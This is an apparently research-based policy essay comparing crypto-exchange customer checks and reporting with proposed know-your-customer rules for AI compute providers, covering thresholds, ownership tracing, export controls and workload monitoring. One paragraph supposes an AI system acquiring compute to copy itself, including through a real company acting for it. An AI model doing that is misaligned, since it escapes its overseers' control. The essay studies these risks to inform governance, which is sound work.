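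A size threshold may work worst for AI research. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Such work could consist of thousands of small experiments, each far below a threshold for a single run.

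If this continues, a small and efficient team could eventually train a dangerous model with the amount of compute many ordinary businesses rent. No threshold could then distinguish that team from those businesses. backslashN called the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

### Lowering the threshold, or asking less of it

One answer is to lower the threshold. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between the two figures.

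David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower figure. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the leading models were at roughly 10^27, about 100 times the threshold, and that the costs could hurt smaller developers and help richer laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure suggested a much smaller gap for most of its own models, which are less than ten times above 10^25, if they exceed it at all.

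Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 will cover more start-ups as compute gets cheaper. But the bill would regulate developers' safety practices, and complying with it would be a much bigger burden than answering a cloud company's questions about a $21 million order.

A threshold can also change over time. The European Commission may amend the AI Act's threshold without a new act of Parliament, and the act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for doing so. BIS can change its TPP limit by issuing another rule. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4 and reviewing the threshold regularly with industry. They also allowed for raising it if society became better at coping with powerful models. Frequent changes would inconvenience a cloud company,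 though less than they would a crypto exchange with millions of accounts to recheck.

Anthropic's disclosure also matters much less if a rule counts the compute a customer buys rather than the compute used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of top speed, these would perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. Even if every Claude model stayed under 10^26, a rule that counted purchases would identify Anthropic within the rule's first week. Officials would use the threshold only to decide which companies to question, and could then ask those companies about their models.

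This works for companies that do a lot of research and serve millions of users, but less well for a newcomer that copies published methods and buys enough compute for one run. How soon such a newcomer could match the leaders is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little for small training runs and help more as runs get larger. A developer that kept its runs very small to avoid a check would lose part of the benefit of these improvements, although a run of 10^25 FLOP might already get most of it.

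Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that a claim about "most" Claude models still allows the largest to have used more than 10^26. If one of those took 3 × 10^26, and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. These numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The biggest buyers can use better methods too, so they will probably stay ahead. A government can therefore still use a threshold to tell who is at the frontier long after smaller buyers can build something dangerous without reaching it.

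Replacing compute with a direct measure of capability would not help a seller. Kaplan's article is mostly about one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories use loss to set common limits on themselves. But loss can't be measured until training has begun, and a cloud company can't see it without access to the customer's work. When the Indian developer asks for 10,000 chips, the Dutch company therefore has no information about loss and can judge the request only by the order itself.

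Governments can go only so far with special thresholds for dangerous subjects, because a seller can't tell from a customer's bill whether a model is being trained on DNA or on film reviews. The revoked threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models comes to about $210,000 of compute, which a university department could afford. To apply it, a seller would have to ask every customer who spent that much what they were training on, and the customers the rule was meant to find would be less likely than honest laboratories to answer truthfully.

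## Checking who the customer is

Once an order is large enough to require a check, the seller has to find out who is really placing it. This is harder when the buyer is a company than when it is a person like Ana, because even a genuine company can be used to hide the person who controls it.

### How an exchange checks a company

Suppose Ana has turned her shop into a company and wants it to hold bitcoin too. She owns 60% of the company, and a holding company owns the other 40%.

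The exchange first asks for proof of incorporation, the registered address, the company's articles, a tax number and a list of directors, and compares them with the company register. It also checks that Ana has the authority to open an account for the company.

Next the exchange looks for beneficial owners. Many countries set the threshold at 25% ownership, and an exchange can calculate an indirect stake by multiplying the shares along the chain. If Ana's cousin Luis owns 70% of the holding company, he indirectly owns 28% of the shop (70% of 40%), so the exchange has to identify him as well as Ana. If Luis and his sister each owned half of the holding company, each would indirectly own 20% of the shop, which is below the threshold. The exchange would still have to ask whether either of them controls the shop in some other way, such as through a right to appoint its directors.

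American rules are looser on this point. FinCEN's rule on the beneficial owners of business accounts covers banks and brokers but not money services businesses, the category that includes most exchanges. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to revise the rule. The three key changes relate to immigration status and how often institutions collect the information.

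The exchange then compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with sanctions lists. A name search isn't always enough, because the US Treasury also treats a company as sanctioned if people on its list together own at least half of it.

The exchange also asks where the money comes from. Ana can show sales records and bank statements, and a €20,000 purchase is easy to explain for a shop with €400,000 in yearly sales.

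The exchange uses all of this to give the customer a risk rating. A local shop with two owners would probably get a low rating. A company that moves money for other people would get a high one, and the exchange would then ask it for more evidence and watch its account more closely.

The exchange repeats the check from time to time, and whenever something important changes. A change of owner matters most, since a buyer with something to hide could take over a company that has already passed. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (March 2026) reports that some foreign firms similarly entered a market by buying an exchange that already had a licence, so they never went through the regulator's original vetting.

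### The same steps for a large cluster

Egan and Heim included most of these steps in their proposal for compute. The provider would collect the same company documents. For each beneficial owner, it would record the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would then check these details against government registers. They expected this to be easy because companies already have the information ready for their banks.

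Registers of company owners may help less than hoped. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from its national register of beneficial owners. In the EU, a 2022 court ruling ended general public access to ownership registers. Crypto exchanges can still consult the EU registers because of their anti-money-laundering duties, but a cloud company would probably have to show a legitimate interest.

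The draft American rule of January 2024 required less than Egan and Heim proposed. Its minimum list of identifying details was suited to finding hackers with small accounts, and did not include how the customer planned to use the compute.

| Step | Exchange | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Incorporation, address, directors | The same |
| Ownership | People who own 25% or control the company | The same people, plus the ultimate parent and where it has its headquarters |
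| Lists | Sanctions lists | Sanctions lists and export-control lists |
| Money | Does it come from crime? | Is someone undisclosed paying? |
| Purpose | What kind of transactions to expect | What the customer will train or run, and why it needs so many chips |
| Actual user | Does the customer trade for others? | Will the customer pass the chips on, and to whom? |
| Later review | Transactions that don't fit the customer | Orders too big for the stated project, or training by a customer that said it would only run a model |

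The main export-control list is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods.

Source of funds matters less for compute, because a banned developer can pay with clean money. It still matters somewhat, because whoever pays for $21 million of compute may well decide what happens to the model. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a sign of high risk and suggest that a customer who can't explain it might lose access.

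The customer's purpose matters more, and it is hard to verify because running a finished model can take as many chips as training one. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the type of cluster, how the chips connect to each other and the number of chip-hours, which the customer has to specify in its order anyway. If a customer says it will answer chatbot queries but wants 10,000 chips on one very fast network, the provider should ask why, since each query needs only a few chips.

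Egan and Heim also list signs that a customer has strong links to a country of concern, including logins from that country, large amounts of data going to or from it, and directors affiliated with its research institutions. Logins and data traffic are more useful than directors' affiliations because they are evidence of who is using the chips. A director's post at a Chinese university is weak evidence, and a provider that relied on it would flag many ordinary AI laboratories.

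### Customers behind the customer

An identity check can be done correctly and still identify the wrong party if the customer is acting for someone else. In crypto, this often involves an unlicensed foreign exchange with an account at a licensed one. The foreign exchange's customers trade through the account, and the licensed exchange doesn't know who they are. FATF calls this arrangement nesting. It can be legitimate, since a small exchange may need a bigger one to find enough buyers and sellers. But some foreign exchanges pose as retail customers when they open the account.

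In Estonia, a licensed exchange accepted several private individuals as customers. Trades on their accounts were far too frequent for private investors, with repetitive timing and an odd mix of small and large amounts. Their email addresses contained the name of an automated trading platform. Estonia's financial intelligence unit later confirmed that the trading service behind the accounts had no licence anywhere. The exchange has since lost its licence.

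Much larger exchanges have made similar or worse mistakes. Binance let big trading firms open sub-accounts for their clients without adequate checks, and two exchanges under US sanctions, Suex and Garantex, operated inside Binance as nested exchanges. Until early 2024, OKX, one of the world's largest exchanges, accepted trades from "non-disclosure brokers", which gave it no identifying information about their customers.

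FATF wants exchanges to look for nested accounts, investigate the firms behind them and restrict or close the riskier accounts. In its July 2026 update, FATF specifically recommends looking for foreign exchanges that pose as retail users.

In sales of computing power, the hidden party could be a reseller's customer or a subsidiary's parent company. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate, where relevant, the companies to which a customer passes on its compute.

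The Estonian exchange had a fair chance of noticing its problem, because a business that trades for many people doesn't behave like one person. A reseller posing as an AI developer might also stand out, with dozens of unrelated jobs starting and stopping at different times. A front for a single developer would be much harder to spot, because it would run one big training job, as it had promised, and its bills would not show who received the finished model.

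Login locations are one clue from crypto that could still help. In a German drugs case that FATF describes, some of the money passed through an account in the name of the defendant's mother. Whoever opened the account used identity documents from a neighbouring country, but all the logins came from Germany. A cloud company could also compare a customer's stated location with where it logs in from, although a careful developer would disguise this.

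### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

In 2024 American officials identified what they call "suspicious activity" and became concerned that advanced chips might have gone to places where US export controls restrict them. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) describes what followed, using information from the US Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and the Justice Department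 then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Huang left the company on 30 August 2025.

Singapore had opened a separate inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected to server purchases. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police there found no offence but gave Huang a warning and barred her from re-entering the country, and that investigations continue.

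The case returned to the news in November 2026 because of a scandal over Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. She is also alleged to have spied for China, but Singapore's government has stressed that its inquiry into her was not about espionage. Megaspeed said it was looking into its own chip export practices and welcomed appropriate scrutiny (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

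None of this establishes that Megaspeed diverted chips or broke export law. The two American departments promise to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. They have confirmed that they had suspicions and investigated, and that Nvidia stopped selling.

The dates are still worrying. If the suspicions arose on the last day of 2024, at least five months passed before Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list. A developer with 10,000 chips could have finished the illustrative 10^25 FLOP run five times in that period. Nvidia acted within weeks of the request for records, so the government may have caused much of the delay.

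The case also shows that a basic company check would have achieved little. Megaspeed was a real company with real offices, but it rented out chips, so Nvidia would also have had to ask about its customers. Megaspeed's old name, 7Road, is also the name of a Chinese games company. That proves nothing by itself, but it would have been a good reason to ask who owned Megaspeed.

### Tracing owners under American export rules

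The 2026 remote access rule requires data centres to find out whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

The duty to check who owns a customer is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Japanese company owns 70% of a customer and a Chinese fund owns 30%. The data centre should find out about the Chinese stake, but it probably wouldn't need a licence, because the ultimate parent is in Japan. It would have to reconsider whether it needs one if the fund had the right to appoint most of the board.

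The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also covers "direct or indirect access" to compute. A data centre that supplies a reseller therefore has to check more than who owns the reseller, because the reseller might be serving a Chinese developer. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies to later changes in use, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

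The US Bureau of Industry and Security had already required customer checks in January 2026, when it began to consider chip sales to China case by case. Under that rule, the recipient of the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The company applying for the licence must also list any remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. These requirements are close to what researchers had proposed for cloud companies, but they apply only to sales that need this kind of licence.

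Even a diligent seller may fail to trace a customer's owners. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on its lists. It soon suspended this "Affiliates Rule", which was due to return in November 2026. The law firm Parker Poe warned in August 2026, in *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks*, that no commercial screening tool could add up stakes held by owners on different lists. If one listed company owns 30% of a customer and a company on another list owns 25%, the software would show two minority stakes and miss the combined 55%. The firm also noted that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may bar a seller from obtaining the ownership data it needs.

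The consultancy S-RM (2026) explains that the Affiliates Rule treats unclear ownership as a red flag in its own right. The exporter must find out who the owners are or get a licence before going ahead. A compute law could usefully copy this, because otherwise a customer with a complicated structure would benefit from not disclosing its owners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published several lists of red flags, meaning warning signs that call for further questions. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* included a red flag for cloud companies that help train a powerful model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in certain foreign countries. That red flag disappeared along with the rule.

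The red flags from May 2025 are mostly about chips being diverted. The cybersecurity firm Coalfire gives the example of a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the American controls began. BIS might treat ignoring the red flags as an aggravating factor in a later case, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

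The 2022 test would work badly for compute rental if providers refused customers who failed it. Every AI company founded since then would fail, including some serious customers. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, raised $1 billion in 2024, about three months after its founding.

### Forged and AI-generated identities

Software can now produce convincing pictures of passports and faces, and can replace a face during a video call. FATF describes recent cases in which attackers posed as job recruiters and used deepfakes to interview victims on video. The attackers then persuaded the victims to install malware or share access to their wallets, and stole more than $1 million in crypto-assets.

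These cases show that a fake face can fool someone in a live conversation, but not how often fake customers get through an exchange's identity checks, which are designed to catch them. Still, FATF wants supervisors to consider controls against deepfakes and synthetic identities. Exchanges are an attractive target because they automate most checks, and a forger who fails can try again under another name.

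Heim and colleagues argue that rules for frontier AI can focus on a small set of key customers, which makes it practical for compute providers to examine each one in depth. If an analyst who costs $1,000 a day spent a working week checking the customer behind the illustrative order of 10,000 chips, the $5,000 bill would be about 0.02% of the order's price. For that money, the analyst could visit the customer's office, phone its bank on a number from an independent source and meet its engineers, which is more than a crypto exchange could afford to do for Ana.

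The argument depends on a high threshold for full checks. If a government required them for everyone who rents a few dozen chips, providers would have to automate the checks, and forgers would have the same opportunities as in crypto.

In-depth checks are also better at detecting fake identities than real people acting for someone else. A developer with $21 million to spend can register a real company and hire a director whose genuine documents will pass any check. A technical conversation might reveal more, because a hired director may not be able to explain what the company plans to train.

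Egan and Heim raise the possibility that a customer is an AI system trying to obtain more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. That would stop an AI system that signed up under an invented name, but not one that persuaded a real company to rent the chips for it.

### A new company asks for 2,000 chips

Suppose a company formed in Ireland six weeks ago asks the Dutch cloud company for 2,000 H100s at its Norwegian site for 90 days. The order comes to 4.3 million chip-hours, or about $13 million at $3 an hour. At 40% of top speed, the chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But their combined speed is about 32 million TPP, above the American rule's 12 million, so the Dutch company has to know where the customer's ultimate parent is.

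The company's age is a reason to ask more questions, but not to refuse.

| What the provider should ask | A good answer | An answer that should stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and controls the company, all the way up? | Named people and companies that match the registers | A refusal, or a chain that ends with a nominee who won't say whom they represent |
| Where is the ultimate parent headquartered? | France, with documents to prove it | China, unless the necessary licence is in place |
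| Who is paying? | Named investors, with bank records | An unrelated company that nobody can explain |
| What are the chips for? | A specific model, and a reason for needing 2,000 chips | A story that changes, or that the company's own engineers can't explain |
| Who will use them? | Its own staff, or customers it names | Customers it refuses to name |
| Where will the staff log in, and where will the model go? | Dublin, and the company's own servers | An undisclosed company in a listed country |
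| What other compute is it renting? | A list of providers and amounts | A list that the provider knows to be false |

The Chinese parent is the only answer in the table that a licence could put right.

Other answers should delay the sale until the company has cleared them up. For example, the company might have a director who also works for a Chinese university, or an investor with a 20% stake whose own owner is hard to identify. The provider could ask for the investment agreement to see whether the investor has any special rights over the board or the finished model. Meanwhile, the provider could let the company test its software on 100 chips, which come to about 1.6 million TPP.

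If the sale goes ahead, the contract should require the customer to report any change of owner, user or purpose, and let the provider suspend access if the customer doesn't. A Chinese developer could buy the Irish company in the second month, after the Irish company has passed every check. The Dutch company might then need a licence to keep supplying it with the same chips.

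## Reporting purchases and tracing them afterwards

Once the Dutch cloud company has checked its Irish customer, it knows who owns that customer and how many chips it uses. The government learns this only if a law requires the provider to report it or officials ask for it later. Crypto firms send suspicious transaction reports to a financial intelligence unit, Travel Rule messages to each other and yearly tax reports to a tax authority. Each has a possible counterpart for compute, but most of these are only proposals.

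### Reports of suspicious customers

When €200,000 passes through Ana's account in an hour, her exchange reports her to the national financial intelligence unit and must not tell her. The unit compares the report with others, perhaps from Ana's bank, and passes the case to the police if it finds grounds to do so. FATF's standards protect staff from lawsuits for breach of confidentiality if they report in good faith.

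In the United States, the reports go to FinCEN. An exchange normally has 30 days to file after it first notices the facts, although it should phone the authorities immediately in urgent cases. The illustrative training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days, so a compute provider with the same deadline could notice something odd on the first day and still file after the training had ended.

Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers report any customer above the threshold that fits a high-risk profile set by the government. Their suggested profile includes unclear funding, links to countries of concern, and requests for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. The reports would go to a new AI unit in the Commerce Department, which would draw on expertise from BIS and FinCEN. A crypto exchange has to judge whether a customer's behaviour is suspicious, whereas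 a compute provider would mostly compare its customer with the profile. That makes the duty easier to follow, but a customer who knows what is in the profile could also avoid being reported more easily.

No general American law requires compute providers to report purchases to the government, and the Cloud Security Act would only permit them to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars providers from volunteering customer records to the government, but it has exceptions. One applies when the customer consents, so a provider could make consent a condition of renting a large cluster. Another lets companies report child sexual abuse material, which federal law requires them to do once they know about it. Heim and colleagues cite laws on such material as an example of compute providers' existing duties. Congress could write a similar exception for large compute purchases.

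### One transfer under the Travel Rule

Suppose Ana wants to send €5,000 in bitcoin to Kenji, a supplier with an account at an exchange in Tokyo. She enters Kenji's name and the bitcoin address that his exchange gave him.

Ana's exchange first has to find out who controls the address, because a bitcoin address doesn't identify an exchange the way a bank code identifies a bank. It can ask her, search an analysis company's database or send a query to other exchanges. Once it has identified the Tokyo exchange, it checks that the firm is licensed, is not under sanctions and can protect personal data. It doesn't have to repeat this check for every transfer.

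Ana's exchange then sends the Tokyo exchange a message with her name, her account number or wallet address, and another detail, such as her home address or date and place of birth. It also includes Kenji's name and wallet address. The message goes over a private network because anyone could read it on the blockchain. FATF requires exchanges to send the details immediately and securely. Several competing networks carry these messages, and they don't all work with one another.

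The Tokyo exchange compares the message with its own records. If the names match and neither person is on a sanctions list, it adds the bitcoin to Kenji's account. If something is wrong, it can hold the bitcoin and ask questions, but it can't refuse the transfer because Bitcoin doesn't let recipients do that.

When crypto-assets move between two exchanges, each exchange verifies only its own customer and relies on the other for the rest. Both keep the information, and investigators can demand it later, but no government automatically receives a copy.

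The procedure breaks down if Kenji's exchange is in a country without a Travel Rule. That exchange may have no system for receiving the message, and local privacy law may prevent it from replying. People in the industry call this the sunrise problem, because the rule takes effect at different times in different places. Under British guidance from 2023, the sending exchange should still collect and verify the details, and store them before it makes the transfer.

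When tokens arrive without the required details, EU law lets the receiving exchange decide, based on the risk, whether to reject them, return them, hold them or ask for the missing information. If a foreign exchange repeatedly fails to send these details, the European exchange must take steps that can end in refusing its transfers, and must report the failures to the authorities.

These rules put pressure on foreign exchanges that want European customers, but other exchanges benefit from staying outside them. According to FATF, some route their customers' activity through weakly supervised countries to reduce their duties, including those under the Travel Rule, and use the savings to offer lower prices.

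### A shared record of large customers

Compute has no close equivalent of Ana's transfer. When a developer splits a training run among four cloud providers, only a file containing the partly trained model moves from one to the next. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, so a provider could see two terabytes leave, but customers also move films, data sets and backups of that size. A Travel Rule for compute would therefore have to track the customer instead of the file, by letting providers or a regulator find out what that customer was buying elsewhere.

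Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch developers who split their purchases. American antitrust law makes this difficult, because competitors could use lists of each other's biggest customers to fix prices or divide up the market. They wanted the government to publish guidance on what sharing the law allows, and thought Congress might have to grant protection. They took some encouragement from an official statement that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, though a customer list is much more useful for fixing prices than a description of a computer virus.

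They also mention a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. One common version works like this:

- Both companies use the same formula to turn each customer's identifier into a number, h.
- Company A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends the results to company B, which raises them to its own secret power, b.
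- Company B's customers go through the same steps in the opposite order.
- A customer on both lists ends up with the same number, because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a.

The companies do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards from the results. If a customer is on only one company's list, the other company sees only what looks like a random number.

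The method would find a developer that signed all four contracts in its own name, but it would miss one that signed through four subsidiaries unless each cloud provider also entered the customer's ultimate parent. A dishonest provider could also enter the names of AI laboratories that aren't its customers to learn whether a competitor serves them. The basic version doesn't add up purchases, though more elaborate versions can.

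A government register would be simpler. Each provider would report its large customers and the amounts they bought to one agency, and no provider would see another's list. If a developer split a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP among four clouds, the agency would find four entries of 5 × 10^24 FLOP under the same parent company. But this one database would contain the purchasing plans of every large AI developer, which would make it a valuable target for spies.

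Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide system. It would combine a register of compute, a chain of custody for chips, checks on buyers and checks on where the chips are after the sale. Auditors would review logs of how the chips were used. Because the system is meant to let governments halt any training run above a set limit, it would have to include chips that developers own. Including those chips would fill the largest gap in a register of cloud customers, but the system would need far more cooperation between governments than FATF has achieved for crypto. The paper does not assume that the political will or the institutions for it exist yet.

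### Yearly tax reports and routine reports on compute

Exchanges also have to report customers even when nothing about them seems suspicious. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules, published its Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. Under it, an exchange asks each customer where they are resident for tax purposes. Once a year it sends its own tax authority the customer's totals for each type of token, including purchases, sales and transfers. If Ana lives in Spain and uses a French exchange, the French authority passes her totals to the Spanish one.

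The EU's version, the DAC8 directive, has applied since January 2026. National tax authorities have until the end of September 2027 to exchange the first year's data, so information about a purchase Ana made in January 2026 could take almost 21 months to reach Spain. The delay does little harm, because Ana can still pay the tax later.

The equivalent for compute would be a routine report of large contracts or clusters. The United States came close to requiring this. The draft rule of January 2024 would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs within 15 days. That September, BIS proposed quarterly reports from companies that trained the largest models or owned the largest clusters, but never finalized the rule.

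Under the 2026 remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will get reports on American companies' chips in the five high-risk countries. Whoever sends the chips submits the reports, as Morrison Foerster explains, so the reports won't show who rents the chips.

To save energy, the EU already requires a yearly report from data centres whose computers need at least 500 kilowatts. The report includes installed power, energy consumption and data traffic in and out, according to a list quoted by Heim and colleagues. An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, so 500 kilowatts would power nearly 400 of them. The 760 H100s at the American rule's limit would need about one megawatt. The energy reports should therefore cover almost every European site with that many chips, although they don't name customers or distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers.

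A worldwide report on large sites would be manageable. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. Only a minority contained AI chips. The total has probably grown a lot since then, but it is still far smaller than the number of crypto customers that exchanges report for tax.

How often companies report matters more for compute than for tax. Suppose the run at four clouds starts on the first day of a month and spends 15 days at each cloud, and every provider reports monthly, within ten days of the month's end. By day 40 the regulator would have figures for the first two stages, which add up to 10^25 FLOP, with 20 days of training left. With yearly reports, the run would normally be over before the regulator heard of it. If providers reported each contract when they signed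 it, the regulator might know before the training started.

| Crypto report | Who receives it | Counterpart for compute | Is the counterpart law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious transaction report | Financial intelligence unit | Report of a high-risk customer to the Commerce Department | No; a US bill would allow voluntary reports |
| Travel Rule message | The other crypto service provider | Shared record of large customers, held by providers or an agency | No |
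| Yearly tax report | Tax authority, then the customer's home country | Routine report of large contracts or clusters to BIS or an EU body | Only in part: EU energy reports and some US chip reports |

A report on a large contract could reveal an AI laboratory's plans months before it announces a model. American export law already keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The EU publishes its data-centre figures only as combined totals. An agency could also ask for a range, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, instead of an exact amount. A range would be precise enough to show that a customer had divided a large purchase among several providers, but less useful to a competitor if it leaked.

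### How investigators trace bitcoin

Reporting depends on someone choosing to send a report or having a duty to do so. Tracing instead starts with a theft or some other event that investigators want to explain.

Most modern bitcoin tracing builds on *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, a 2013 study by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues. They used two rules to work out which addresses belonged to the same owner. One rule is that addresses used together to fund a payment probably belong to one person or company, because the payer has to sign for each address with its private key.

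The other rule concerns change. Suppose Ana received one bitcoin in a single payment and now wants to spend 0.3. Her wallet software has to spend the whole amount, so it sends 0.3 to the seller and returns most of the remaining 0.7 to Ana, often at a new address. An investigator who can tell which of the two receiving addresses is Ana's new one can add it to her group.

To name the groups, the researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and labelled 1,070 addresses by hand. They then applied their rules to put names, mostly of businesses, to more than 1.8 million addresses. To learn which person used an exchange, an investigator still has to ask the exchange, usually with a court order or subpoena.

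Both rules can fail. Some mixing services combine payments from many people into one transaction, so the addresses seem to have a single owner. Mistakes about change can be worse, because one wrong link joins two whole groups of addresses. In an early attempt, the researchers' software put the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road in the same group. They then made the rule stricter. They didn't know who owned the addresses, so they had to estimate the rule's error rate from how people later used them, and their estimate was less than 1%.

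In 2022 Meiklejohn and other researchers tested several such rules against groups of addresses that Chainalysis had supplied as known examples. Older rules for finding change made far more false links than a new one that looked for consistent patterns in how a wallet builds its payments. This was a better test than the one in 2013, though the reference data still came from a company that sells tracing software rather than from the addresses' owners.

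The accuracy of tracing software came up in an American court in the case of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. A Chainalysis employee testified in 2023 that she knew of no scientific study of the error rate of the company's software. The judge admitted the evidence anyway, and a jury convicted Sterlingov in 2024. Investigators who obtain an exchange's records can use them to check the software's results, but this does not help an innocent customer whose exchange closes an account because of a wrong label.

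### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in crypto-assets, mostly ether, from Bybit, one of the largest exchanges. The FBI blamed North Korea within days. The thieves spread the tokens over many addresses and swapped most of them for bitcoin, largely through THORChain, a decentralised service that doesn't ask users for identification. Analysts watched much of this happen on public ledgers.

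Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that about 69% of the stolen money was still traceable and 28% had "gone dark". Only 3.8%, less than $60 million, was frozen. The analysts could see where most of the money was but had no power over whoever held the keys. THORChain had no customer accounts that an official could order it to freeze.

Tracing sometimes succeeds years after a theft. Thieves took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and in 2022 American agents seized about 94,000 of them, by then worth $3.6 billion. The ledger still showed where the coins had moved. But the agents needed the private keys to seize them, and they found those keys in a suspect's online storage account after obtaining a search warrant.

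A government can't seize a trained model in this way once copies have spread. Tracing compute would mainly help it punish the developer, correct its estimate of who can train large models, and stop the same customer from renting more chips.

### What a cloud company's records show

Investigators tracing compute purchases would have the provider's own records instead of a public ledger. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of several providers and interviewed six of them to find out what records they collect.

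| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, hours of use | Yes | Almost impossible |
| Whole cluster | Power use, traffic between computers | Yes | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| Individual computer | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
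| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | – |

As in crypto, the reported quantities are more reliable than the names. A customer can sign up with false details, but can't easily use 10,000 chips while appearing to use 1,000. To avoid appearing as a large customer, a buyer has to split the purchase or buy through other companies.

A provider can estimate a customer's operations from chips and hours, or measure them more directly. Chips' built-in counters record how many instructions they carry out, and the provider can also measure how fast data moves in and out of their memory. With these measurements, the provider can tell busy chips from idle ones.

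Even an exact total doesn't show how much compute the customer used to train a model. According to Egan and Heim, developers repeat and refine their work, so their total compute can be two to four times what the training itself needs. A customer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The records don't contain the model or the data, and they show the customer's purpose only indirectly.

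### Telling training from other work

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges between them and little traffic to or from the internet. A chatbot service has more internet traffic, and its workload rises and falls with the number of users.

Under one proposal, the provider would first ask the customer to declare what it will do with the chips. Software would compare the declaration with the pattern of use, and staff would follow up unclear cases. For example, a customer might say that it trained several small models instead of one large one, and the provider could check this against its records.

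The software has done well in tests, but the tests were fairly easy. One program, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing training from a chatbot service is a different task. Heim and colleagues add that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to hide what they were running.

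They also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if providers report the results to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, and ten of them are training runs that it should report. Software that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so more than four in five of its warnings would be false. With so few jobs, staff could check all of the about 60 warnings by talking to the customers.

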